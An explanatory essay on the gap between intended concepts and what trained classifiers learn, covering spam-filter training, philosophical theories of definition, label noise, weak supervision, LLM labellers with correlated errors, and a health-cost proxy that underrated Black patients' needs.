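# How correct a concept's definition must be for machine learning: proxies and rules of thumb in learned classifiers

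## What is the gap between a concept and what a classifier detects?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Hospitals use classifiers to flag scans that may show a tumour, political scientists use them to find newspaper reports of protests, and email services use them to filter out junk. In machine learning, engineers collect many past cases, label each with the answer they think is right, and run a procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. Then they apply the rule to new cases. The engineers have a concept in mind, such as illness, protest or junk, and the rule they get agrees with it to some degree. How closely the two must agree before anyone should rely on the rule is a practical question for engineers and a disputed one in AI safety.

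### How a spam filter learns

A simplified spam filter is enough to show where the two can come apart. Suppose an email service represents each message by a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, one for each word or sender that it keeps track of: 1 if the word or sender occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. The filter holds a weight wᵢ for each of them, plus a constant b. It adds up the weights of everything present,

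s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which engineers read as the probability that the message is spam. If p comes out above some threshold, say 0.5, the message goes to the junk folder.

Training sets the weights. They start at zero. For each past message the training procedure compares p with the recorded answer y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail, and changes every weight by

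Δwᵢ = η(y − p)xᵢ

where η is a small step size. If a message containing the word "prize" has p = 0.3 and somebody reported it as spam, then y − p is 0.7, and the weight on "prize" goes up by 0.7η, as does the weight on every other tracked word in the message. After millions of these nudges, words that turn up mostly in reported mail tend to carry positive weights, and words that turn up mostly in ordinary correspondence tend to carry negative ones.

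The update uses the message, the current weights and y. It doesn't use the company's written policy or what the company meant by "spam". Only the recorded answer, y, indicates which way the weights should move. It is therefore useful to distinguish four things that people usually call by the same name.

The *intended concept* is what the system's builders want it to detect, in this case mail the recipient doesn't want. The *definition* is a statement of what falls under the concept. For example, the company's policy might define spam as "unsolicited commercial messages sent in bulk". The *label* is the answer recorded for a training example, here whether the recipient clicked "report spam". The *learned criterion* is the rule the trained filter applies through its weights and threshold, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

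Each of these can introduce an error. The concept itself may be unsettled. One customer reads the supermarket's weekly offers and her neighbour deletes them, and if the company has never decided whose wishes count, there is no right answer about whether the offers are spam. The policy covers only bulk mail, so it leaves out a con man's carefully researched letter to one pensioner, even though nobody would want that letter. Labels go wrong because people click "report spam" on newsletters they signed up for, which is quicker than finding the unsubscribe link. Even if every label were right, most of the reported mail in the training set might happen to have come through one cheap mailing service. The filter would then learn a large weight for that service and send a parish newsletter that uses it to the junk folder.

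These errors don't simply pile up. A pensioner who reports the con man's letter supplies a label that is closer to the intended concept than the policy is. Write c, d, y and h for the answers that the concept, the definition, the label and the learned criterion give on a message. If h and c differ, then at least one neighbouring pair in the chain must differ too, so

P(h ≠ c) ≤ P(h ≠ y) + P(y ≠ d) + P(d ≠ c).

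If the three figures on the right are 2, 5 and 4 percent, the filter could misclassify up to 11 percent of the mail, or none of it if the errors fall on the same messages and cancel out. The usual test of a classifier holds back some labelled examples and counts how often the trained rule reproduces their labels. This measures only P(h ≠ y), so a company whose filter scores 98 percent knows that it predicts clicks well.

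### What a correct definition would be

Whether the company could get its definition right depends on what counts as right. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional standard: a list of conditions that are individually necessary (everything under the concept meets each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all falls under the concept). For "bachelor", the stock example, the conditions are being unmarried and being a man. The conditions must also hold across possible worlds, meaning in every way things could have been. A list that fits every bachelor now living therefore fails if there could be a bachelor whom it leaves out.

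According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the theory is attractive because one list explains how people acquire a concept, how they sort things under it, and what it refers to. But philosophers have found very few such lists, and none that everybody accepts. For a long time the standard definition of knowledge was justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged it in 1963, and most philosophers now agree that it is wrong or at least incomplete, but after dozens of papers they have not agreed on a replacement. Given that difficulty, someone writing a spam policy is unlikely to have more success defining "unwanted".

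Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) argues that for many words, no set of features is shared by everything the word covers. His example is "game". Board games, card games and ball games resemble one another, but each feature that looks essential is missing from some game. Patience has no competing players. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Wittgenstein calls these likenesses family resemblances, because they overlap and criss-cross as build, eye colour and gait do among members of a family. He anticipates the reply that the common property is all the features joined with "or", and dismisses it as playing with words.

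He also denies that lacking a boundary makes a word defective. People could use "one pace" as a measure of length before anybody fixed it at 75 centimetres. They can still draw a sharp line for a special purpose, as a spam policy does, since a filter has to either deliver a message or not. But another of his examples shows a problem for anyone who writes instructions, which is that a definition written in advance can exclude only what its writer thought of. Someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. The protest seems fair even if the speaker hadn't thought of dice when he asked.

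In *Family Resemblance*, McGinn calls the notion of family resemblance "a misconceived idea best dropped", although his objection is not to the claim that mere similarities unite games.

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) looked for attributes shared by all members of six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each category had twenty members, ranging from good examples to poor ones, such as a chair and a telephone for furniture. The study had 400 students list attributes of these items, with twenty students per item and a minute and a half for each. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false of an item and added any that were plainly true of it but that the students had listed only for other members. In four of the categories, a single attribute held for all twenty members, and in the other two, none did. Even the shared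 attributes would have made poor definitions, because three of the four also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" does for fruit.

Rosch and Mervis next scored each attribute by the number of members that had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes. The total measured how much an item had in common with the rest of its category. The ranking by total closely matched earlier ratings of how good an example each item was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two; for fruit the figures were 16 and none. This may explain why the students, after hearing the results, still insisted that common attributes must exist. A person who hears the word "fruit" thinks of oranges and apples, which do share many attributes.

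This result is weaker evidence against the classical theory than people sometimes take it to be. The experiment recorded only what students could list in ninety seconds, and Rosch and Mervis grant that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a defining attribute. The result is also strongest for broad categories. When they repeated the exercise with pictures of narrower kinds of thing, such as chairs and cars, the students listed many more attributes that all the members shared. The data do support the claim that people's sense of what belongs in a category follows overlapping attributes much more closely than it follows a checklist.

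Psychologists built prototype theory on findings like these. It holds that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the relevant properties, with no single property required. The spam filter does nearly the same thing when it adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. Rosch and Mervis tie their measure to *cue validity*, the number of times an attribute occurs with a category divided by the total number of times it occurs. If "prize" turns up in 90 spam messages and 10 wanted ones, its cue validity for spam is 0.9. So the lack of a definition is not in itself a defect in a filter, because a weighted sum may roughly match the structure of the concept.

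An email filter that only adds up words shares the prototype theory's best-known weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of a dog that surgeons have altered to look like a raccoon. Most people, including children, judge that it is still a dog. People seem to rely on resemblance for quick judgments but look for something beneath the appearance when they reflect. Similarly, a fraudster's word-for-word copy of a real bank notice is still fraudulent, but the filter can't tell it from the original. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several further theories to cover such cases, and the structure of concepts is still an open question.

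Even though strict definitions are scarce, a category's boundary can be wrong if it captures no statistical structure in the world, as Zack Davis argues in the forum essay *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* A company could define spam as mail from senders whose names have an even number of letters. A classifier could apply this clear definition without a single mistake, but learning that a message is "spam" in this sense would tell nobody anything else about it. Learning that a message is spam in the ordinary sense makes it more likely that thousands of others received the same text and that the link in it is unsafe. Rosch similarly argued that a culture's categories serve to give the most information for the least mental effort, and that they can do so because the perceived world already has structure.

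Usefulness for prediction can't be the only test, because Wittgenstein's special purposes also count. A regulator, for example, may have good reason to draw a line where the statistics show no gap. But Davis's argument matters for training. A learning procedure can find a rule that carries over to new cases only if some feature of the examples correlates with the labels, and even an exact definition doesn't guarantee that.

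### The featherless biped

*Vitae philosophorum* by Diogenes Laertius (1925, in Hicks's translation) recounts a famous joke about a failed definition. Plato had defined man as a featherless two-footed animal, to applause. The philosopher Diogenes of Sinope plucked a fowl and brought it into the lecture room, saying "Here is Plato's man". Plato's school then added "having broad nails" to the definition. The incident may never have happened, because Diogenes Laertius lived more than five hundred years after Plato. The World History Encyclopedia's *The Life of Diogenes of Sinope in Diogenes Laertius* dates him to the 3rd century CE.

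Plato's phrase "featherless biped" fails as a definition of a human by the classical standard, since a featherless biped that isn't human is possible and Diogenes produced one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless considers it a *sufficient pointer*, his term for a description that picks out the right things in the world as it is, without defining them. Anyone in ancient Athens who sorted the obvious objects around them into featherless bipeds and everything else would have ended up with the humans in one group. Diogenes made his counterexample rather than finding one already in the city. Adding broad nails to the description repaired the pointer for the time being, but Armstrong says that someone with enough means and persistence could have produced a featherless, broad-nailed biped that wasn't human.

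Men who had lost a leg in war were a different kind of exception from the chicken. Athens surely had some, and Plato's phrase was wrong about them from the start, because they were human but not two-footed. Such men were few, so a person who used the phrase to sort Athenians would have made mistakes at a low and fairly steady rate. A rule of thumb is like this, in that it is right often enough to be useful and people know it has exceptions. But nobody could have predicted the chicken from that steady rate, because there were few or no plucked fowls walking around Athens before Diogenes plucked one, and afterwards there could be as many as he chose to pluck.

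Spammers can exploit the gap between unwanted mail and the features a filter detects. A sender who notices that messages with the word "prize" are blocked can write "pr1ze" instead, or pad the message with sentences from somebody's holiday letter. This changes the mail without changing the filter's weights or the concept of unwanted mail.

Armstrong thinks many proposals about what an AI system should value are also sufficient pointers, which makes them risky to give to a system that will maximise them. He has since worked on how a concept might extend sensibly to unfamiliar situations, the subject of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

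### Defining a concept and specifying it

One response to these problems is to stop writing definitions. Kaj Sotala took this approach in *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, a 2015 workshop paper. In the abstract, quoted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, he argues that advanced AI systems may have to act on fuzzy concepts, such as well-being or rights, that cannot be given an explicit formal definition.

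Sotala's solution is to distinguish *defining* a concept, which means giving necessary and sufficient conditions for it, from *specifying* it, which means doing anything that reliably gets the concept into the system, including building a system that can learn it. He cites humans as evidence that this can work. The findings he reviews suggest that the brain generates its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms, so a machine that used similar ones might arrive at similar concepts. He also lists serious obstacles: human thought depends on having a human body, it carries leftovers from evolution, people settle many concepts socially, and engineers would need a way to compare a machine's concepts with their own.

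The email company is specifying when it trains a filter on clicks, and this does remove the need for a perfect policy. But the filter now depends on the choice of examples, the labels and the learning procedure instead of a definition, and these can fail in ways that are harder to see. Anyone can read a policy and notice that it leaves out the con man's letter. To find out what a trained filter does with that letter, someone has to think of the letter and run the filter on it. Wittgenstein remarks that when people explain a word by giving examples, they intend the examples "to be taken in a particular way". Another person usually takes them in that way, but the builders of a learning procedure have to check whether it does.

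P(h ≠ c) is the probability that the learned criterion h and the intended concept c give different answers. It is always relative to a population of cases, such as last year's mail or the creatures of Athens before Diogenes plucked his chicken. It can therefore be small either because the criterion matches the concept nearly everywhere or because the cases on which they differ are rare. Anyone relying on a classifier needs to know whether the criterion is right on the cases that occur, and whether the passage of time, an opponent or the system's own actions change which cases occur.

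## Can a classifier learn a concept from wrong labels and rules of thumb?

The email company trains its filter on clicks, and some of the clicks are wrong. The filter can still end up more accurate than the clicks it learned from, and several mediocre rules combined can be more accurate than the best one alone. Both results depend much less on how many errors there are than on which emails they affect.

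### Labels flipped at random

Messages with the same tracked words and sender look alike to the filter. Let p be the share of messages in one such group that recipients really don't want. The filter does best to junk the whole group if p is above one half and to deliver the whole group if p is below one half.

Now suppose a software fault flips each recorded answer with probability r, whatever the message. A message then carries the label "spam" either because it is unwanted and the fault spared it or because it is wanted and the fault flipped it. The share labelled "spam" is therefore

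p̃ = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½). If r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so p̃ exceeds one half exactly when p does. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.3, p̃ is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.58. Nearly a third of the labels are wrong, but most of the labels on these messages still assign them to the junk folder.

The fault shrinks the distance between the share and one half from 0.20 to 0.08, a factor of 2.5. Random fluctuations in a share shrink only with the square root of the number of cases, so the company needs about six times as many messages to tell which side of one half the share is on. If r reaches 0.5, the labels carry no information and no amount of data helps.

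The fault doesn't have to strike all messages equally. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the flip rate may vary with the features. The best decisions stay the same as long as, among messages that look alike, the rate is equal for wanted and unwanted mail and below one half. Their general formula has one flip rate for unwanted messages, ρ₁, and another for wanted ones, ρ₀:

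p̃ = (1 − ρ₁)p + ρ₀(1 − p).

When the two rates differ, the boundary can move. If people fail to report 30 percent of unwanted messages and never report a wanted one, a message with p = 0.7 has p̃ = 0.49, so the filter delivers it even though most recipients don't want it.

Menon and colleagues also show that the result holds only for a threshold of one half. A cautious company might junk a message only when p is above 0.9. With 30 percent random flips, p̃ can never exceed 0.7, so a filter that keeps the 0.9 threshold would junk nothing. A company that knows the flip rate can lower the threshold to 0.66, the value of p̃ when p is 0.9. But if the flip rate varies between kinds of message, no single threshold is right for all of them.

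With more than two categories, the right answer can still be the most common label at much higher error rates. Suppose there are ten categories, 85 percent of the labels are wrong, and the wrong ones are spread evenly. The right answer then gets 15 percent of the labels and each wrong answer gets about 9 percent. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that evenly spread errors are harmless up to a rate of (K − 1)/K for K categories, which is 90 percent for ten. They also prove that errors are harmless for every underlying problem only if they favour no wrong answer over any other, although their rate may differ from case to case. If every case has one certain answer, it is enough for the right label to be the most common one for each kind of case.

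### Errors that fall on one kind of case

Real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. Suppose 5 percent of the company's mail consists of newsletters, and recipients want 80 percent of them. The email program displays its "report spam" button where newsletters usually have a "read more" link, so people accidentally report 40 percent of the newsletters they want. Every other label is right. The share of newsletters labelled "spam" is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, and a filter that can't tell one newsletter from another will mark them all as spam.

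Only 1.6 percent of the labels in this example are wrong, yet the filter misfiles 4 percent of all mail. It would have misfiled 1 percent if it had delivered every newsletter. In the earlier example, 30 percent of the labels were wrong and, given enough data, no decision changed. More data doesn't help with the newsletters, because it only raises the filter's confidence that they are junk. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that flips aimed at particular cases create a new decision boundary. Tests that add noise without regard to the features therefore give results that are too optimistic.

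No algorithm can remove this problem from noisy labels alone. Zhu and colleagues consider problems with K categories in which the noisy labels may carry no usable information about a share ε of the cases. In the worst case, any method that sees only the noisy labels has an error rate at least (K − 1)/K × ε higher than the best possible classifier, however much data it has. They also show that the simplest method, training as if every label were correct, comes close to that limit. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) similarly find that, with two categories, learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

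How much this matters in practice depends on the kinds of mistakes labellers make. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing that treats a label as the true answer distorted by the item's difficulty, the labeller's stable tendencies, and momentary lapses such as fatigue. They applied it to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for clear ones. For an otherwise typical item, the fitted odds imply an error rate of roughly 6 percent if it is clear and 35 percent if it is ambiguous.

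Part of that gap comes from the method, because Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the pattern of the labels. They also tried counting as errors only the labels that the same person rejected two months later. By this measure, ambiguous items were no more error-prone than clear ones, and the largest differences were between people. Some of the apparent errors were therefore disagreements between people who each stood by their own reading, so the unsettled concept was as much a problem as careless labelling.

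Human errors do cluster, but clustering does harm only where a wrong label is more likely than the right one. Zhu and colleagues studied small photographs in ten categories, for which the worst available human labels were wrong 40.21 percent of the time. They trained one simple classifier on the correct labels and another on the human ones. From the probabilities that the two assigned, they conjecture that a wrong label is more likely than the right one for at most 4 percent of the pictures. When they fitted a simple classifier to the bad labels, using image features that another network had learned without any labels, it classified 95.71 percent of the test pictures correctly. Everyday objects are an easy case, since people who mislabel a cat don't all choose the same wrong animal. Results may be quite different where one particular mistake is tempting.

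### Rules of thumb that vote

Instead of collecting labels one at a time, the company could write down rules of thumb. For instance, it could treat a message as spam if it mentions a prize, if the sender is less than a day old, or if its link leads somewhere other than where it appears to lead. Suppose each of three such rules is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

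0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The majority vote of the three rules is right 89.6 percent of the time, which is better than any single rule. If the three rules are one rule written three ways, they always agree, and the vote is right 80 percent of the time.

*Weak supervision* means training a classifier on the combined output of many easily obtained but imperfect sources like these. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely known system for doing this. One of its tasks was to find passages in medical papers reporting that a chemical causes a disease.

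In Snorkel's first step, experts write *labelling functions*, short programs that either label a case or abstain. One checks whether the word "causes" appears between the chemical and the disease. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word isn't there. Other functions look up the pair in an existing database. Snorkel runs all the functions over a large collection of unlabelled text and records their outputs in a table.

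The second step estimates how accurate each function is, without any correct answers to compare it with. This sounds impossible, but a case with three rules shows how it works. Suppose rule i is right with probability aᵢ whichever answer is true, and the rules err independently. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong. If mᵢⱼ stands for twice their rate of agreement minus one, a little algebra gives

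mᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1), and therefore (2a₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃.

We can calculate the right side of the second equation from the votes. If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of cases, rules 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and rules 2 and 3 on 62 percent, then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and rule 1 is right 90 percent of the time, assuming it is better than chance. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for rules 2 and 3. Snorkel handles many functions and frequent abstentions, so it uses a more general method, which searches for the accuracies that make the whole table of votes most probable.

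Snorkel uses these accuracies to weight the votes. Suppose a rule that is right 95 percent of the time votes "true" and two rules that are each right 70 percent of the time vote "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 19 to about 5.4 in favour of "true". Snorkel outputs a label with its probability, in this case "true" at 78 percent.

The third step trains an ordinary classifier on these probabilistic labels. Because the classifier is trained on the full text, it can learn features that none of the rules use, rather than just imitate their combined vote. Ratner and colleagues give the example of a sentence about myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, appearing as weakness after a patient received magnesium. None of their 33 labelling functions voted on this sentence, but the trained network correctly identified it as a report of a chemical causing a disease.

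Across the applications tested, models trained with Snorkel came within an average of 3.6 percent of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. On five tasks, the weighting improved label accuracy by only 0.1 to 7.0 points over a plain majority vote. Users still needed a small set of correct labels for development and testing.

Ratner and colleagues also show how badly the second step can fail. In their example, five of ten rules are coin flips that always agree with one another, and the other five are right 99 percent of the time and err independently. A model that assumes all ten rules are independent will rate the coin flips as 100 percent accurate and the good rules as 50 percent accurate, because perfect agreement among five rules is best explained by all of them being perfect, and the good rules match them only half the time. Snorkel therefore searches the votes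 for pairs of rules that agree more than their accuracy would explain, and corrects for them. This handles near-copies of a rule but not a mistake that every rule shares, because such a mistake produces no disagreement to detect.

A better protection is to choose rules that draw on different evidence. *SALUS* (2026) uses weak supervision to find wrong official answers in test sets for programs that turn questions into database queries. Its rules check what a query returns when it runs, how it is built, and whether it matches the intent of the question. On 298 manually checked tasks, rules of different kinds had an average correlation of 0.081. Leaving out one kind lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, by up to 0.0436. But a correlation that low probably also means the rules are individually weak. Two rules that were each right 80 percent of the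 time and made independent errors would correlate at 0.36 if good and bad answers were equally common.

### When no available rule is correct

So far the filter could make whatever decision the labels favoured for each group of similar messages. A real learning procedure picks from a limited set of rules, and none of them may match the concept exactly. *Agnostic learning*, a framework Michael Kearns and colleagues set out in 1994, drops the assumption that the set contains a correct rule. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the set.

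For a finite set of N rules the guarantee is easy to state. If the learner has at least

n = (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

labelled examples and picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on them, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is within ε of the best in the set. With that many examples, the error rate measured for every rule is likely to lie within ε/2 of the true one, so choosing by the measured rates costs at most ε. For a thousand rules, a margin of five points and 95 percent confidence, about 8,500 messages are enough. If the best rule is wrong 30 percent of the time, though, the learner may end up wrong 35 percent of the time and still satisfy the guarantee.

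The error rate here is the rate of disagreement with the labels. If labels are flipped at a constant rate r, a rule that is wrong about the concept with probability e disagrees with the flipped labels with probability r + (1 − 2r)e, so the ranking of the rules stays the same. The flips do shrink the gaps between rules. If r is 0.3, a rule within five points of the best on the flipped labels may be 12.5 points behind it on the concept. The newsletter errors can change the ranking, and the learner will then choose the wrong rule with high confidence.

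Minimising the error rate directly is also impractical, because a small change to a weight usually alters no decision, so the error rate gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth quantity called a *surrogate loss*. If q is the probability of spam that the filter outputs, as distinct from the true share p, the usual loss is −ln q when the label is "spam" and −ln(1 − q) when it isn't. For a message reported as spam, the loss is 1.20 if q = 0.3 and 0.11 if q = 0.9. Each update in the spam filter's training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this loss.

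Minimising this loss produces the right decisions if the filter is flexible enough. Averaged over messages that look alike, the loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. The output is then above one half exactly when p is. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved the general result in 2006. They call a loss *classification-calibrated* if, for every p other than one half, the score that minimises the average loss falls on the correct side of the threshold. A convex loss (one whose graph is straight or curves upward like a bowl) meets this condition exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero, as a function of the score counted as positive when it agrees with the label. Driving such a loss to its lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest possible value. Menon and colleagues use this result to extend their conclusions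 to the losses that engineers use in practice.

"Lowest possible" means lowest among all scoring functions, and a restricted set of rules may not include the function that achieves it. Suppose the filter scores a message by multiplying its number of links by a single weight w, with no constant term. Ninety percent of the messages are spam with one link each, and 10 percent are wanted digests with twenty links each. Every label is correct. A positive w marks every message as spam and is wrong 10 percent of the time, while a negative w delivers every message and is wrong 90 percent of the time. At w = 0, the slope of the average loss is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.55, so training makes w negative and ends with the worse rule. The digests outweigh the spam because their scores change twenty times as fast as w changes. If the filter also had a constant term, it could classify every message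 correctly.

Random noise can cause the same kind of failure. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, who showed that for some problems, randomly flipped labels are enough to make a filter that adds up weights no better than guessing, if it is trained with any of a broad family of convex losses. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, compared several losses and found that minimising the error rate tolerates noise well. Squared error tolerates only uniform noise, and the other losses they studied don't tolerate noise at all. These results describe the worst case, and noise often does less damage in ordinary problems. When Zhu and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to two overlapping clouds of points, random flips did little damage until their rate came close to one half.

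A large network can be so flexible that it reproduces wrong labels one by one instead of averaging them out. When Zhu and colleagues trained an entire image network on noisy labels, accuracy fell as the noise increased. To avoid this, they fitted only a simple final layer to the noisy labels and took the layers beneath it from a network that had not been trained on them.

### Language models as labellers

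Large language models (LLMs) now produce many of the labels in new training sets, and these can be better than the human labels they replace. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. Standard systems had scored between 79 and 83 percent on this task for a decade. Relabelling the usual training text with a leading LLM, and changing nothing else, raised the scores of three of these systems by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Hand-made test sets also contain errors. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that on average 3.4 percent of the labels in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks were wrong.

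Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much worse a model gets when more of its training labels are wrong. The model answers multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a complaint. An LLM wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. In some runs they chose these at random, and in one they always used the option that a model trained without the added errors most often confused with the right one.

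| Wrong labels added | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.4 |

When 20 percent of the labels were wrong, errors that all pointed to one tempting option did more than twice as much damage as scattered errors. In a question with twelve options, scattered errors leave the right label with 80 percent of the examples and each wrong label with about 2 percent, while concentrated errors give one wrong label 20 percent. The right label is still the most common in both cases, so for clear-cut questions the damage should disappear with enough data. But the training set was small, and Khan and Misri estimate very roughly that it was as useful as 1,098 clean examples with scattered errors and only 455 with concentrated ones. They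 made one run per noise level, and the test examples came from the same LLM as the training examples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A second LLM from a different family also labelled the test examples. It disagreed with the first on 3.5 percent of them. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on questions with named options, it chose the confusable option, somewhat more often than expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the errors of real LLM labellers resemble the more harmful kind.

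There is much stronger evidence that LLMs make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so, generally, did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak labellers with strong ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by voting.

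Shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose three models are each right 80 percent of the time, all make the same mistake on a tenth of the cases, and err independently on the rest. The majority is then right about 86.9 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent if all the errors were independent. Adding more models that share these mistakes can never raise the majority's accuracy above 90 percent.

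Voting removes errors peculiar to one labeller, so it helps more when more of the errors are of that kind, and published results vary accordingly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, found that voting among five models slightly lowered agreement with human labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), however, voting among LLMs raised agreement with human coders by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, almost as much as the 0.08 gained from voting among humans.

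More elaborate ways of combining labels face the same difficulty. The standard method, which dates from Dawid and Skene (1979), estimates how often each labeller gives each possible answer for each true answer. *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026) describes the label models of weak supervision as the same method adapted to programmed rules, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends such methods when several LLMs agree poorly. But they assume that labellers err independently once the true answer is fixed, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that LLMs with overlapping training data violate this assumption. If most of the models share a misconception, a method that judges reliability by agreement will give those models the most weight, as it does with Snorkel's five identical coin flips. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for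 LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) therefore includes the dependence between models in the calculation.

The overall error rate of a set of labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier can learn the concept from them. That depends on whether the errors are independent of the features of the case and of one another. A company can check the first by having people recheck labels separately for each kind of message. In the newsletter example, a random sample of 100 messages would contain one or two wrong labels, which the company would probably ignore, but a sample of 100 newsletters would contain about 32, all of them wanted newsletters marked as spam. The company can check the second by looking at whether different labellers got the same rechecked cases wrong. Both checks require someone to judge the messages against the intended concept, since another count of clicks would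 only repeat the error.

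## What happens when the labels record something other than the concept?

The people who accidentally reported newsletters they wanted would have admitted the mistake if asked. Labels can also miss the concept without any such mistake, when they accurately record something else. For example, a hospital that wants to find the patients who most need help may have no record of need, but it has an exact record of what each patient's care cost. A system trained on those costs will predict cost rather than need.

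To see why more data doesn't help, write a patient's label as y = n + b + e. Here n is the patient's true need, e is a random error that averages zero, and b is a distortion that depends on what kind of patient it is. A model trained to predict y settles on the average label among patients whose records x look alike:

E[y | x] = E[n | x] + E[b | x].

With enough patients, the random errors cancel out, as the random flips of the spam labels did. The distortion remains, and the model reproduces it more precisely as the data grow. Extra inputs can make the distortion worse. For example, distance from the nearest clinic may help predict patients' spending even if people who live far away are just as ill as everyone else.

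### Health-care costs in place of health needs

The best-known case is a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, they applied such tools to about 200 million people each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their health records from 2013 to 2015.

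The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual ones would have found very little bias.

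But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The two findings fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm could reproduce the gap without data on race, because the past costs and treatments among its inputs already reflected it.

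Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking to estimate the effect on enrolment. They compared white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The swaps used the conditions patients had that year, which nobody could have known in advance, so a real algorithm would probably have raised the share by less.

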